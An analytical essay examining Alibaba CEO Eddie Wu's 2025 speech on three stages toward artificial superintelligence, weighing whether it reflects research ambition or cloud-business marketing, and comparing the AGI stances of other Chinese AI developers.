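# Eddie Wu's 2025 Apsara Conference speech on artificial superintelligence

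## What Wu said: three stages from today's AI to superintelligence

Eddie Wu is chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba and also heads Alibaba Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to other companies. On September 24, 2025, he gave a speech at Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou about how AI might come to surpass people. Wu argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level general abilities, is only a starting point, and he set out three stages on the way to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

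Jack Ma founded Alibaba with a group of partners in his Hangzhou home in 1999. Wu was the youngest of the 18 founders and one of the company's first programmers, according to a Chinese newspaper profile, *马云最信任的那个男人走向前台* (2023). He had joined an earlier company of Ma's straight after a computer science degree, bringing a floppy disk of small programs to the interview. He became Alibaba's chief executive in September 2023. *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Afra's essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes him as a reserved, technically minded man who rarely speaks in public.

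Alibaba Cloud held 35.8% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, more than the next three companies combined, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia cited in KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). Its AI models are called Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese), and anyone can download many of them. At the time of the speech, Wu counted more than 600 million downloads and 170,000 models that other developers had derived from Qwen. A year later, the figures were above 3 billion and 300,000, according to *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (2026), a report in Zhejiang province's daily newspaper, 浙江日报.

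The conference grew out of a 2009 forum for website developers and took its present name in 2015, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy that translated Wu's 2024 keynote. In that speech, on September 19, Wu said that the world was still in the early stages of a transformation toward AGI. He told developers to stop looking for the next hit phone app, because AI's greatest potential lay in "taking over the digital world and transforming the physical world". He said "true AGI" would need larger models with broader knowledge and more complex reasoning, and that competing at that level would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. He did not mention superintelligence, which was the subject of his 2025 speech.

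### AGI and ASI in Wu's terms

Two English versions of the 2025 speech circulate. The fuller one is in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). The shorter one, which ChinaTalk printed under Afra's essay, keeps the outline but drops much of the reasoning.

Wu defined AGI as a system with "human-like general cognitive abilities". He said its goal is to free people from 80% of routine work so that they can create and explore. He did not explain where the 80% came from. It is an aim in the fuller translation but a forecast of what AGI will do in ChinaTalk's.

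Wu defined ASI as a system that surpasses human cognition and can improve itself, which he called self-iteration. A machine that outperformed every human scientist but could not improve itself would not qualify. He said ASI could produce "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers", who would work at unimaginable speed on medicine, new materials, clean energy, climate change and even interstellar travel.

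In both transcripts, Wu says that AGI "now appears inevitable". In Afra's essay, a few paragraphs above ChinaTalk's transcript, the same line reads "now appears to be a certainty". 李 (2025), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, an article for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, paraphrases Wu's claim as 已是确定性事件, roughly "is already a certain event". "A certainty" is closer to this than "inevitable", though the difference is small, and the Chinese paraphrase lacks the "appears" of the English versions. A phrase that 李 puts in quotation marks matters more. In it, ASI is to surpass humans 全面, "across the board", so superhuman ability in one or two subjects would not be enough.

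### The three stages

Wu called the first stage the emergence of intelligence, in which AI learns from humans. Over the past few decades people put nearly all of their recorded knowledge on the internet, and large models developed general abilities by training on enormous quantities of that text. They first became able to converse and understand what users intend, and gradually developed the ability to reason over several steps. As evidence, Wu said that within about three years AI had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of a PhD, and had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. He used the Olympiad comparison loosely, having already credited models with the mathematics of gold medalists at the 2024 conference.

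In the second stage, autonomous action, AI assists humans. Wu placed the industry at this stage in 2025. A person sets the goal, and an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) breaks it into steps and works through them. Tool use makes this possible. With access to a shipping company's software, for example, a model can book a shipment rather than only explain how to do it. Wu compared AI's tool use to toolmaking in human evolution.

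He admitted that agents were still at an early point and mostly handled short, standardized tasks. For longer and more complicated tasks, he thought programming was the critical factor. An agent that can write and test its own code does not have to wait for someone to supply the right tool. With that ability, Wu said, agents could in theory solve "infinitely complex problems", and users would only have to describe what they wanted in their own language. This claims too much. If programming alone were enough for any problem, AI would not also need the new kinds of data he asked for when describing the third stage.

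The second stage also prepares for the third. Wu expected that agents and robots might one day outnumber people. As they spread through factories, offices and homes, he expected them to connect AI to most real-world settings and the data those settings produce. In his account, AI gets its new data through use rather than from a separate research program.

The third stage is self-iteration, in which AI surpasses humans. Wu named two requirements, raw data from the physical world and self-learning.

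Wu's case for raw data starts from the observation that AI had advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and programming. People created the knowledge in these fields and expressed it in text, so a model trained on the text has direct access to that knowledge. In other fields, it has only what people wrote about the subject. Wu called this second-hand data and argued that a system that learns from human summaries inherits their limits.

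His example was a car company's chief executive planning next year's model. The usual method is round after round of customer surveys and internal meetings about which features to add or keep. An AI system that receives the survey results is in much the same position as the people in the meeting. Suppose instead that it had all the underlying data from the vehicles. A survey can record that owners say they value some driving mode; the cars' own records would contain how often they switched it on, on which roads, and what it did to the battery. From patterns of that kind, Wu said, AI could design a car far better than anything the discussions would produce. (ChinaTalk's transcript leaves the example out, although Afra retells it in the essay.)

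The example works well for half of the problem, since usage records would correct faulty memories and guesses about how people drive. But they contain much less about a feature that no existing car has, or about what a buyer would pay for it, and a new product's success often depends on those two things. Even with more complete records of last year's cars, a company would have to try something and see what happens to find them out.

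Wu supported the example with a comparison to self-driving cars, where engineers moved from writing rules by hand to "end-to-end" training, in which a model learns directly from sensor data. When he used the same case in 2024, he said the models had learned from vast amounts of video of human driving and came to drive better than most drivers. The comparison supports the claim that training on raw recordings can work better than writing rules. But the recordings were of people driving, and "better than most drivers" falls short of the superhuman ability he wanted the example to illustrate.

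Wu described two kinds of self-learning without distinguishing between them. In one, a model keeps learning while it is in use. Every interaction adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, and the adjustments accumulate over countless rounds of action and feedback. In the other, models take over the work of AI engineers. They build the infrastructure for their own training, improve the flow of data into it and upgrade their own architecture. AI researchers call this second process recursive self-improvement, since each improved system can help design the next. Wu said that the two processes would yield an early form of ASI, after which technological progress would accelerate beyond imagination.

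Part of this was commonly expected at the time. Two weeks earlier, at a conference in Shanghai, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Richard Sutton had said that AI was beginning to reach the limits of human data and would move into an "era of experience" centred on continual learning, as China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reported. Alibaba Cloud's own chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren, was more cautious than Wu about how near self-iteration was. He told interviewers that it still required solutions for obtaining raw data, memory that spans text, images and sound, and feedback that a system can generate by itself, according to 李. These requirements make up most of the third stage.

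### Does AI need physical data to surpass humans?

Wu said that to go beyond human abilities, AI "must directly access more comprehensive, raw data from the physical world". Two earlier results, neither of which required measurements of the physical world, show that this does not hold in every field. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that was given the rules of the board game Go and learned only by playing against itself. It won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and improve the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

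Wu could reply that he had already set mathematics and programming apart as fields that text captures completely. His claim is safest when limited to subjects such as cars or living cells, where the written record leaves out much of the detail. A system that has only that record will struggle to surpass the people who wrote it. The results in Go and matrix multiplication don't contradict this narrower claim, which also covers most of what Wu promised from ASI, since new medicines and materials have to work outside the computer.

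The restricted claim still poses a problem for the order of the stages. If AI can surpass people at Go, or improve on their best algorithms, from text and computation, then it can surpass humans in some fields while agents in others are still at the assisting stage. Self-improvement may not have to wait for physical data either. Improving an AI model is largely programming, mathematics and experiments run on computers, and much of that work is in fields that Wu considered already well supplied with data. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026), a report for the Chinese site DoNews, describes an Alibaba model that spent more than a month in 2026 revising its own training. Wu's two requirements for the third stage could therefore be met at different times, with self-improvement well under way before AI has much direct contact with the physical world.

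The rules of Go determine who has won a game, and a computer can check whether a proposed algorithm multiplies matrices correctly. Both DeepMind systems could therefore learn whether an attempt had succeeded without asking a person. Raw physical data matters in Wu's argument partly for the same reason, because it can correct a system without relying on human opinion. Perhaps the general requirement is reliable feedback, which physical data provides in fields where no computer can check the answer. That would fit both the matrix and car examples, and it would explain why the car is harder, because a design can be judged only after somebody has built and sold it.

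### Where AGI comes in

Wu gave no date for AGI or ASI and no measurement for deciding when one stage had ended and the next begun. KrASIA called the 2025 keynote "a concrete roadmap", which is a generous description of the stages. It also likened them to Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, but those levels are based on the share of skilled adults a system outperforms. Wu's stages can't be used to grade a particular model that way, because they describe kinds of activity (learning, assisting, surpassing), and a single model can do all of them at once.

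The only date in the speech with any connection to ASI was 2032, by which Wu expected the energy consumption of Alibaba Cloud's data centers to reach ten times its 2022 level. He presented the investment as a way to "welcome the era of ASI", so a listener could easily have mistaken this energy forecast for a prediction of when superintelligence would arrive.

Wu also did not say where AGI falls in the sequence. While describing the second stage, he called better programming a necessary step on the path to AGI, which implies that AGI had not arrived when that stage began. The third stage ends in an early form of ASI, so AGI has to come either late in the second stage or during the third. *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (zhangxinyue, 2025), published that day on the business news site TMTPost, described AGI as a future step between today's agents and ASI.

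Six weeks later, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on November 7, 2025, Wu went through the stages again and this time linked AGI to the second. The edited English transcript in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes the second stage as "the transition toward Artificial General Intelligence", and Wu believed that the industry was "at its very beginning". The third stage is the realization of ASI, which "remains far in the future".

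TMTPost's summary above that transcript opens with the claim that AGI was "no longer just a concept but a present reality". Wu's own words do not support this. He placed the industry at the very beginning of a transition toward AGI, and the evidence he offered was modest, namely that agents could perform a wide range of digital tasks and operate certain devices. The Chinese wording from September may help explain how such a reading arises. In the phrase used in 李's report for Huanqiu, 已 means "already", and a hurried reader could take it to mean that AGI is already here, but it refers to the certainty of AGI. In both the Chinese report and the English transcripts, AGI was still to come.

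The Wuzhen version is clearer than the original, and more cautious. In Hangzhou, Wu had said that the path to ASI was "becoming clearer before our eyes", without indicating how long it was. A clear path can still be long, so the two statements are compatible, but someone who had heard only the first would probably have expected ASI sooner. Wu returned to the more hopeful wording at the next Apsara Conference, in September 2026. According to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026), he said that the technical path to ASI was gradually becoming clear and that Alibaba planned to train models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters as a further step toward it. The 2025 flagship had a little over one trillion. Outsiders can check whether Alibaba meets this target, but it measures model size, and Wu has not said how size relates to reaching the third stage.

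## A research goal or a way to sell cloud services?

After describing the three stages, Wu turned to the computer industry and Alibaba Cloud's place in it. He predicted that large AI models would become the next operating system and that a "super AI cloud" would become the next computer. Alibaba sells both, so some analysts saw the superintelligence argument as a sales pitch, while others thought Wu meant it.

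### Models as the operating system, the cloud as the computer

An operating system, such as Windows or Android, sits between a computer's hardware and the programs people use. Wu expected large models to take over that role. In his comparison, as translated by Geopolitechs, natural language replaces programming languages, agents replace applications, and the context (the text a model is working from) serves as memory. Shared protocols connect the model to tools and connect agents to one another.

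Wu argued that software has been expensive to write, so companies have built it only for high-value uses. If a model can write a program from a plain request, people can have software for needs too small to justify hiring a developer. He expected the number of potential developers to grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. Their programs would run on models and consume computing power with every use.

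He also thought that each person might one day have dozens or even hundreds of agents working around the clock. Serving them would take millions of processors, along with energy, networks and storage, and Wu concluded that perhaps only five or six super AI clouds in the world could manage it. These clouds would deliver AI as tokens, which he called "the electricity of the future." Tokens are the small units of text or other data that companies use to measure and charge for model use.

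Scale is a reason to expect few suppliers, but Wu did not explain why there would be five or six. Electricity is also an odd comparison for a seller to choose. A kilowatt-hour is the same whichever power station it comes from, so buyers mostly care about the price. If tokens became interchangeable too, Alibaba would struggle to earn more than a utility does. Wu was counting on tokens to differ in quality when he promised customers "world-class intelligence".

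The two predictions are also in some tension. Wu called today's practice of reaching a model over the internet primitive, like terminals sharing one mainframe, and expected models to run on all kinds of devices. But a super AI cloud that generates "the vast majority" of AI capabilities is itself rather like a mainframe. He mentioned collaboration between cloud and device but didn't say how they would divide the work, though Alibaba Cloud's income depends on that division.

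Wu wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of the AI era. Google gives Android away and earns money from the services around it. Similarly, anyone can run a downloaded Qwen model without paying Alibaba, but developers who have built on Qwen are natural customers for Alibaba's cloud. Wu said the reason for opening the models was that they would reach far more uses than closed ones.

Alibaba has been less open with its best models. The first Max model that people could download was Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, although Geopolitechs had described Qwen3-Max, the flagship released on the day of the speech, as open source. Its successor, Qwen4-Max, went on general sale on November 16, 2026, after a five-day preview, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower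 API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba did not release the weights (the model's trained parameters), according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026), though the company plans to open smaller Qwen4 models. Customers who want the best Qwen model now have to use Alibaba's own services.

Wu presented Alibaba Cloud as a "full-stack AI service provider" that supplies everything from chips and data centers to models and tools for building agents. The company was already carrying out a three-year plan, announced in February 2025, to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure, and Wu promised to add more. He expected data center energy use to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, or about 26% a year.

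That is modest compared with his claim that token use was doubling every two to three months. At that rate, use would grow 16-fold to 64-fold in a year. Wu expected either demand growth to slow sharply or each token to need far less energy.

### A sales pitch or a belief

NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, published in early October 2025, quoted two specialists who saw Alibaba's commercial interests in the speech. Irene Zhang, an editor of ChinaTalk, said Wu's vision was "directly based on Alibaba's business model" and called the company's commercial strategy and its public views on ASI "symbiotic". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, found it notable that Alibaba had set such a grandiose goal, but said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services".

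Plenty in the speech supports them. Even when Wu described life after ASI, he imagined each person with the equivalent of 100 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, working on their behalf. Five days later, Alibaba (2025) published an account of the conference that covers the investment plan, the new models, faster networks and customers such as AstraZeneca China, but doesn't mention superintelligence. If ASI had been the company's main message, Alibaba would probably have included it.

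In a note above Afra's essay, Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, wrote that the valuations of Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle suggested markets wanted to fund companies that stood to gain enormously if AI succeeded. Alibaba's leaders therefore had "every financial incentive to pump this narrative". He thought the jump in Alibaba's share price, which he attributed to cloud growth and the spending plan, was probably the best explanation for the change in tone. The jump came after the speech, so it can explain what Wu said only if he expected it. That is plausible, because a company with such expensive plans needs willing investors. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August 2026 to pay for AI, mainly infrastructure.

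Afra Wang thought Wu believed in superintelligence. She stressed how unusual the speech was for Alibaba and for Wu, who had been quiet for years. In 2020 Jack Ma publicly criticized China's regulatory system, and the stock-market listing of Ant, an Alibaba affiliate, then collapsed. After that, she wrote, large Chinese technology companies stopped describing grand futures and talked about compliance and stability instead.

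A reserved man can also speak out for commercial reasons, so I would put more weight on what Wu said than on his decision to speak.

Wu needed only the second stage, in which agents consume tokens, to sell cloud services. He also said that self-iteration requires raw physical data and models that retrain themselves, which adds little to a sales pitch, and he was frank about the limits of current agents. Schneider emphasized incentives but also found Wu's delivery sincere.

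Wu could believe in ASI and sell cloud services without contradiction. If superintelligence needs enormous computing power, anyone who wants to build it needs data centers, and renting them out helps pay for them. The agents that customers pay for would also collect the real-world data that Wu wanted for the third stage. His sincerity is therefore hard to test, and it may not matter much. It is more useful to ask whether Alibaba would do anything for ASI that it would not do for its cloud business.

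### Why the shares rose

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 9.7% to a four-year high on the day of the speech, according to the Reuters report *Alibaba shares leap on Nvidia partnership, data center plans* (Mo and Baptista, 2025). Its New York shares closed 8.2% higher, according to *Alibaba Stock Surges Over 8% on Spending Boost* (Li, 2025). NBC News attributed the gains to the words "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" on the screen in Hangzhou.

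The share price is not evidence for that, because on the same day Alibaba also promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan, released Qwen3-Max, announced its first data centers in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and agreed to work with Nvidia on AI for robots and other machines. Mo and Baptista attributed the rise to this news, and neither they nor the analysts Li quoted mentioned superintelligence. Angelo Zino of the research firm CFRA expected the spending to speed up cloud revenue, and Chelsey Tam of Morningstar thought investors still undervalued Alibaba's AI cloud. Even minute-by-minute prices would not help much, because Wu made the ASI argument and the spending pledge in the same 23-minute speech.

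The gains did not last. By the time Alibaba published its results in November 2026, its shares had fallen about 43% since the start of the year in both cities, according to *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (凤凰网财经, 2026). Wu had discussed ASI again only two months earlier.

### Spending and targets since the speech

At the September 2026 conference, Alibaba (2026) announced a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032. For comparison, Chan (2026) reports in *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'* that SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in mid-2026. The new target is easier to check than the tenfold rise in energy use, because Wu's 2025 speech gave no figure for 2022.

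Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, presented the Zhenwu V900, a processor for training and running models. It has three times the performance of the previous chip, and mass production is due to begin in early 2027. Alibaba was training Qwen 4 and planned to follow it with models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. It released Qwen4-Max within two months, but at 2.4 trillion parameters the model was the same size as its predecessor.

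Wu also talked more like a supplier than he had a year before. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports his forecast that machines would eventually do 1,000 times as much thinking as people and that top-level thinking would become a "scalable commodity". He extended his comparison with electricity, likening chips to generators and the cloud to the grid. But he had not dropped superintelligence, and according to 李's DoNews report, he described recursive self-improvement as the specific path to it.

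Alibaba has clearly spent the money. Its three-year, 380 billion yuan plan averages about 32 billion a quarter. According to 饶, capital spending was 67.8 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the September quarter, together almost a third of the planned total.

The comparison is inexact because the quarterly figures cover the whole Alibaba group, including its online shops and supermarkets, while the plan covers only AI and cloud infrastructure. Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) lists the company's reasons for the increase in the September quarter. Alibaba was adding computing power faster and buying more ordinary processors for agents, but chip components had also become more expensive, and the timing of purchases varies. Higher prices raise spending without adding capacity. Group-wide spending was still 60% higher than a year earlier.

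Alibaba said it was investing to meet customer demand. Wu has also said he expects investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within three years, 饶 reports. A company would build data centers on those terms whether or not it believed in superintelligence. The spending shows that Wu was serious about the cloud business, but it is much weaker evidence of his commitment to ASI.

Alibaba's plans then met an obstacle when the US Commerce Department extended its export controls on November 16, 2026. According to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026), sellers now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and large data centers need one to offer substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Three days later, Wu told investors that the 20-gigawatt target might come down and that capital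 spending might fall somewhat, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*.

He kept the commercial goals for 2030, which are $100 billion in revenue from outside cloud customers and a 20% profit margin. The new rule directly restricts the supply of chips and computing power, so the capacity target was likely to be affected first even if Alibaba does not put revenue ahead of capacity.

### The self-improvement experiment

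The best evidence that superintelligence is a research goal for Alibaba is a 2026 experiment in which a model revised its own training for more than a month. Over 33 cycles, Qwen3.8-Max designed the training process, prepared and checked the data, ran experiments and diagnosed failures without human involvement. The updated model scored 45 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, up from 40.

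Wu had assigned this kind of work to self-iteration a year earlier. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from it. Alibaba credited the higher score to the model's own training improvements and to post-training techniques, which prepare a model for particular tasks after the main training run. On September 2, TMTPost's *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max* reported that Alibaba had updated the model after dedicated post-training for coding and office work. If this was the same update, that post-training could account for some or most of the five points.

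A fair test would compare the model with a second copy that had the same post-training without the 33 cycles. It would also help to know what a team of engineers could have achieved with the same computing power in the same month.

Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from time to time, so scores from different versions may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports a score of 52, on a version with nine tests, for a Qwen model with about one-ninetieth as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max. A model that small is unlikely to be better than the flagship, so the two models' scores probably come from different versions. The rise from 40 to 45 is meaningful only if Alibaba used the same version both times.

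The total also does not show whether the improvement was recursive, which would require a model improved in one cycle to do better work in the next. The gains might have grown over the 33 cycles, or nearly all of them might have come in the first few. A technical report with the score after each cycle would settle this. *Qwen de Alibaba se entrenó solo 33 veces sin humanos* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a web-hosting company's blog, mentions a public repository for the run, but Alibaba's announcement gives only the number of cycles and the two scores.

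The model also worked on a chip component for more than 60 hours and reduced its area by 42%. According to 李, it adapted the software that runs a smaller Qwen model to a T-Head chip it had never encountered, raising output by 96%. Both results would make tokens cheaper to produce. Research on self-improvement can evidently pay for itself in the cloud business, so even a successful experiment would not prove that Alibaba was pursuing ASI for its own sake.

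### Evidence that would separate the readings

A choice that costs Alibaba cloud revenue would be the most informative evidence, and the chip shortage may force one. In November 2026 Wu said that T-Head's best chips would go first to developing models at Alibaba and a few close partners, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). The company would buy other kinds of chips too, to run models for customers. Alibaba can't rent out a chip while using it to train the next Qwen model, so this priority counts somewhat in favor of a research goal, although better models also attract customers.

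This policy would be stronger evidence if Alibaba kept to it while paying customers waited. Wu expects cloud growth to slow from 53% in the September quarter to between 30% and 45% next year, so Alibaba will be under pressure to rent out whatever computing capacity it has.

Research spending would be another guide, but Alibaba's accounts combine its model laboratory with its consumer and office apps. Together they lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, more than the 8.8 billion the cloud business earned. Part of the loss came from running the Qwen app, so outsiders cannot tell how much went into research. Separate figures for the laboratory would help, especially if they showed spending on continual learning or raw physical data before any customer had asked for it. If Alibaba instead dropped that work whenever it failed to lower costs or bring in sales, Sheehan's description would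 fit better.

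## What the speech shows about Chinese developers' ambitions

When Wu gave the speech, many Americans thought that US companies were chasing AGI while China built practical applications for factories, hospitals and government offices. A Chinese chief executive promising superintelligence seemed to contradict this view, and NBC News reported the speech as a sign of a shift in China's approach. The dispute combines three separate questions: what Chinese companies want, what the state directs them to do, and what they have the computing power to do.

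### The case that China was not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke had made the best case for the common view ten days earlier, in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought today's methods would probably fall short of it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. They did want to move the economy away from low-cost exports, and hoped widespread use of AI would help. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a state project for AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

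China's State Council had published its plan for spreading AI, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, in August 2025. The "AI+" plan covers six fields, from science and industry to public administration. It aims for more than 70% "penetration" for agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

Sheehan pointed out in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the plan does not cite AGI as the driver of these changes and pays little attention to the most advanced models. He could not rule out that the public focus on applications was meant to hide an AGI program. But China's money, chips and skilled people are scarce, and he expected AI+ to be the Communist Party's largest effort to mobilize them in the coming years. If the Party is directing them toward applications, applications are probably its priority.

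This argument is strong for the Chinese government but weaker for Chinese companies. The Wire China's headline contrasts China with "U.S. companies", but most of the evidence about China concerns officials and their advisers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described the Trump administration as fairly skeptical about AGI, so comparing the two governments would have made the countries look more alike.

The AI+ plan also allows for more ambitious work. It supports research into new model architectures and very large computing clusters, and it encourages companies to sell cloud computing and "Agent as a Service". Alibaba could follow the plan for years while pursuing superintelligence, because Wu's second stage depends on the spread of agents that the plan promotes.

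### Was Alibaba the first?

Afra Wang thought the common view had been right until Wu spoke. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), the newsletter version of her essay, she described a "faith gap" in Chinese technology circles, where people talked about AGI constantly without believing in it. She traced the big companies' caution to the period after Ant's listing collapsed, when regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion and crushed the private tutoring industry. Even a Tang dynasty poem that the head of the delivery company Meituan posted online drew official scrutiny. She considered Wu's speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had "seriously evangelized" superintelligence.

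NBC News made the broader claim that Alibaba was the first established Chinese technology giant "to explicitly invoke AGI and ASI". This is wrong about AGI, which Wu had already talked about at the 2024 conference. On February 20, 2025, he also told investors that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", according to MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Alibaba (2025) used the words "primary objective" in its own summary of the call.

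AGI was not in the prepared remarks that Alibaba published. Wu brought it up in February when a Citigroup analyst asked how spending on AI would affect cloud revenue and profits. He defined AGI as AI that can achieve 80% of human capabilities. He said that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so AGI could influence or even replace up to half of global GDP. He was presenting those wages to investors as a potential market. Wu later promised to free people from 80% of routine work, a figure that may come from his February definition of AGI.

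ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had also declared an interest in AGI before the speech. On January 23, 2025, ByteDance's *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* announced Seed Edge, a research program that aims for "breakthroughs in general intelligence". The program had its own computing power and a longer period for judging results. One of its research directions was to train models on raw data from the real world, so that language would no longer limit their intelligence. Wu made much the same argument eight months later, when he complained about second-hand data. Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department "Seed", Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* reported that ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that one goal for 2025 was to push the boundaries of intelligence rather than to focus on measures such as its chatbot's daily users.

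Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, publicly played down AGI in May 2024. He said it would probably take more than ten years and that the future of AI lay in applications, according to Yicai Global's *AI Tech Is Not Improving Fast Enough, Baidu CEO Says*. His emphasis was the same in January 2026, when he told Time (2026) that China's approach was pragmatic and likened the American pursuit of AGI to the Manhattan Project.

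Tencent also distanced itself from Wu's vision. At Davos that month, the head of its cloud business, Dowson Tong, said people tend to imagine "one big super system" and call it AGI, when in fact different models serve different purposes. Tencent Cloud (2026) published the remark in a press release about offering customers a choice of models, so Tong, like Wu, was promoting cloud services, but with an opposite account of AI's future.

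Afra Wang's claim about superintelligence is better supported than NBC's. ByteDance's announcement and Wu's February answer were both about AGI and did not go beyond it. The September speech was new for a Chinese company of Alibaba's size because Wu presented AGI as a step toward superintelligence.

### What the developers say they want

Helen Toner, then interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told NBC News that the common view of China as "focusing solely on applications" was wrong, because some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence. She added that this interest came mainly from smaller startups such as DeepSeek.

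Toner and The Wire China disagree less than it first appears, because some Chinese developers can want AGI without the country racing toward it. Toner's examples are enough to refute the common view, since it includes the word "solely", but they do not show how widespread the interest in AGI is.

On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and the startup Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), the speakers included Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, and senior figures from Moonshot AI, Tencent and Alibaba. AGI was by then a respectable subject among Chinese developers, but they did not all mean the same thing by it.

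Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said the appeal of AGI was in "long-tail problems", unusual problems for which people can't find a solution elsewhere. He took the idea from a founder of the agent company Manus, according to aiproem's *Qwen Launches Personal Assistant. Notes From AGI Next Summit*. This is a much more modest goal than a machine with human-level general abilities. Lin also said he thought technological progress was linear and only people's perception of it was exponential. Less than four months earlier, Wu had told his audience that progress would eventually accelerate beyond imagination. Lin was not answering Wu, and progress could be linear now and accelerate later, but Lin was noticeably less excited than Wu, Alibaba's chief executive.

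Tencent's Yao Shunyu, who had recently arrived from OpenAI, thought that using existing models better could multiply their returns by 10 or even 100 without making them any smarter. aiproem noted that this opinion was convenient for someone who had just joined Tencent. Yao also raised a problem for Wu's third stage. A system that learns by itself needs a goal, and he said researchers had not even defined what the target task would look like.

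Tang was dissatisfied with current methods for another reason, saying that more spending was bringing smaller gains. He expected a new paradigm to emerge in 2026, with Zhipu trying to lead it. He and other speakers also thought chatbots were reaching their limits. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, emphasized agents, according to Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026).

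The startup MiniMax gave the account of self-improvement closest to Wu's. Its vice president, Mars Xue (2026), told the Shanghai Forum that MiniMax had defined AGI from the start as an agent that could pass for human in language, images and sound. He described five levels of development, from casual conversation to running a complex organization. At the fourth, he said, a model can innovate and will first help develop its successor. Xue said this "self-recursive" process was already speeding up progress in coding.

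Yet he also said that MiniMax's mission was "not to become a super-intelligent machine" but to share the benefits of AI with everyone. He thus accepted much of the mechanism in Wu's third stage while rejecting superintelligence as the goal. He did not explain how a company could keep the process going without eventually reaching superintelligence.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, summed up the Chinese attitude as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). He granted that some founders talk about AGI but thought it was not the overriding goal for most of them. His view fits Baidu and Tencent well but not what Wu told investors, and it is doubtful for ByteDance, which set aside scarce computing power to pursue AGI.

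A chief executive's speech is good evidence of the goal the company wants to be known for. Wu's speech doesn't show what ByteDance or Tencent wants, and Lin's remarks suggest that it is an imperfect guide to opinion even inside Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's founder, Wang Jian, probably wasn't disagreeing with Wu when he argued in July 2026 that the next foundation models need scientific data (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud founder*). Wu had already asked for data that goes beyond human summaries, and scientific measurements would be a good example. The two men may still have had different priorities, since Wu announced plans for much larger models two months after Wang's comment.

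### What the state directs

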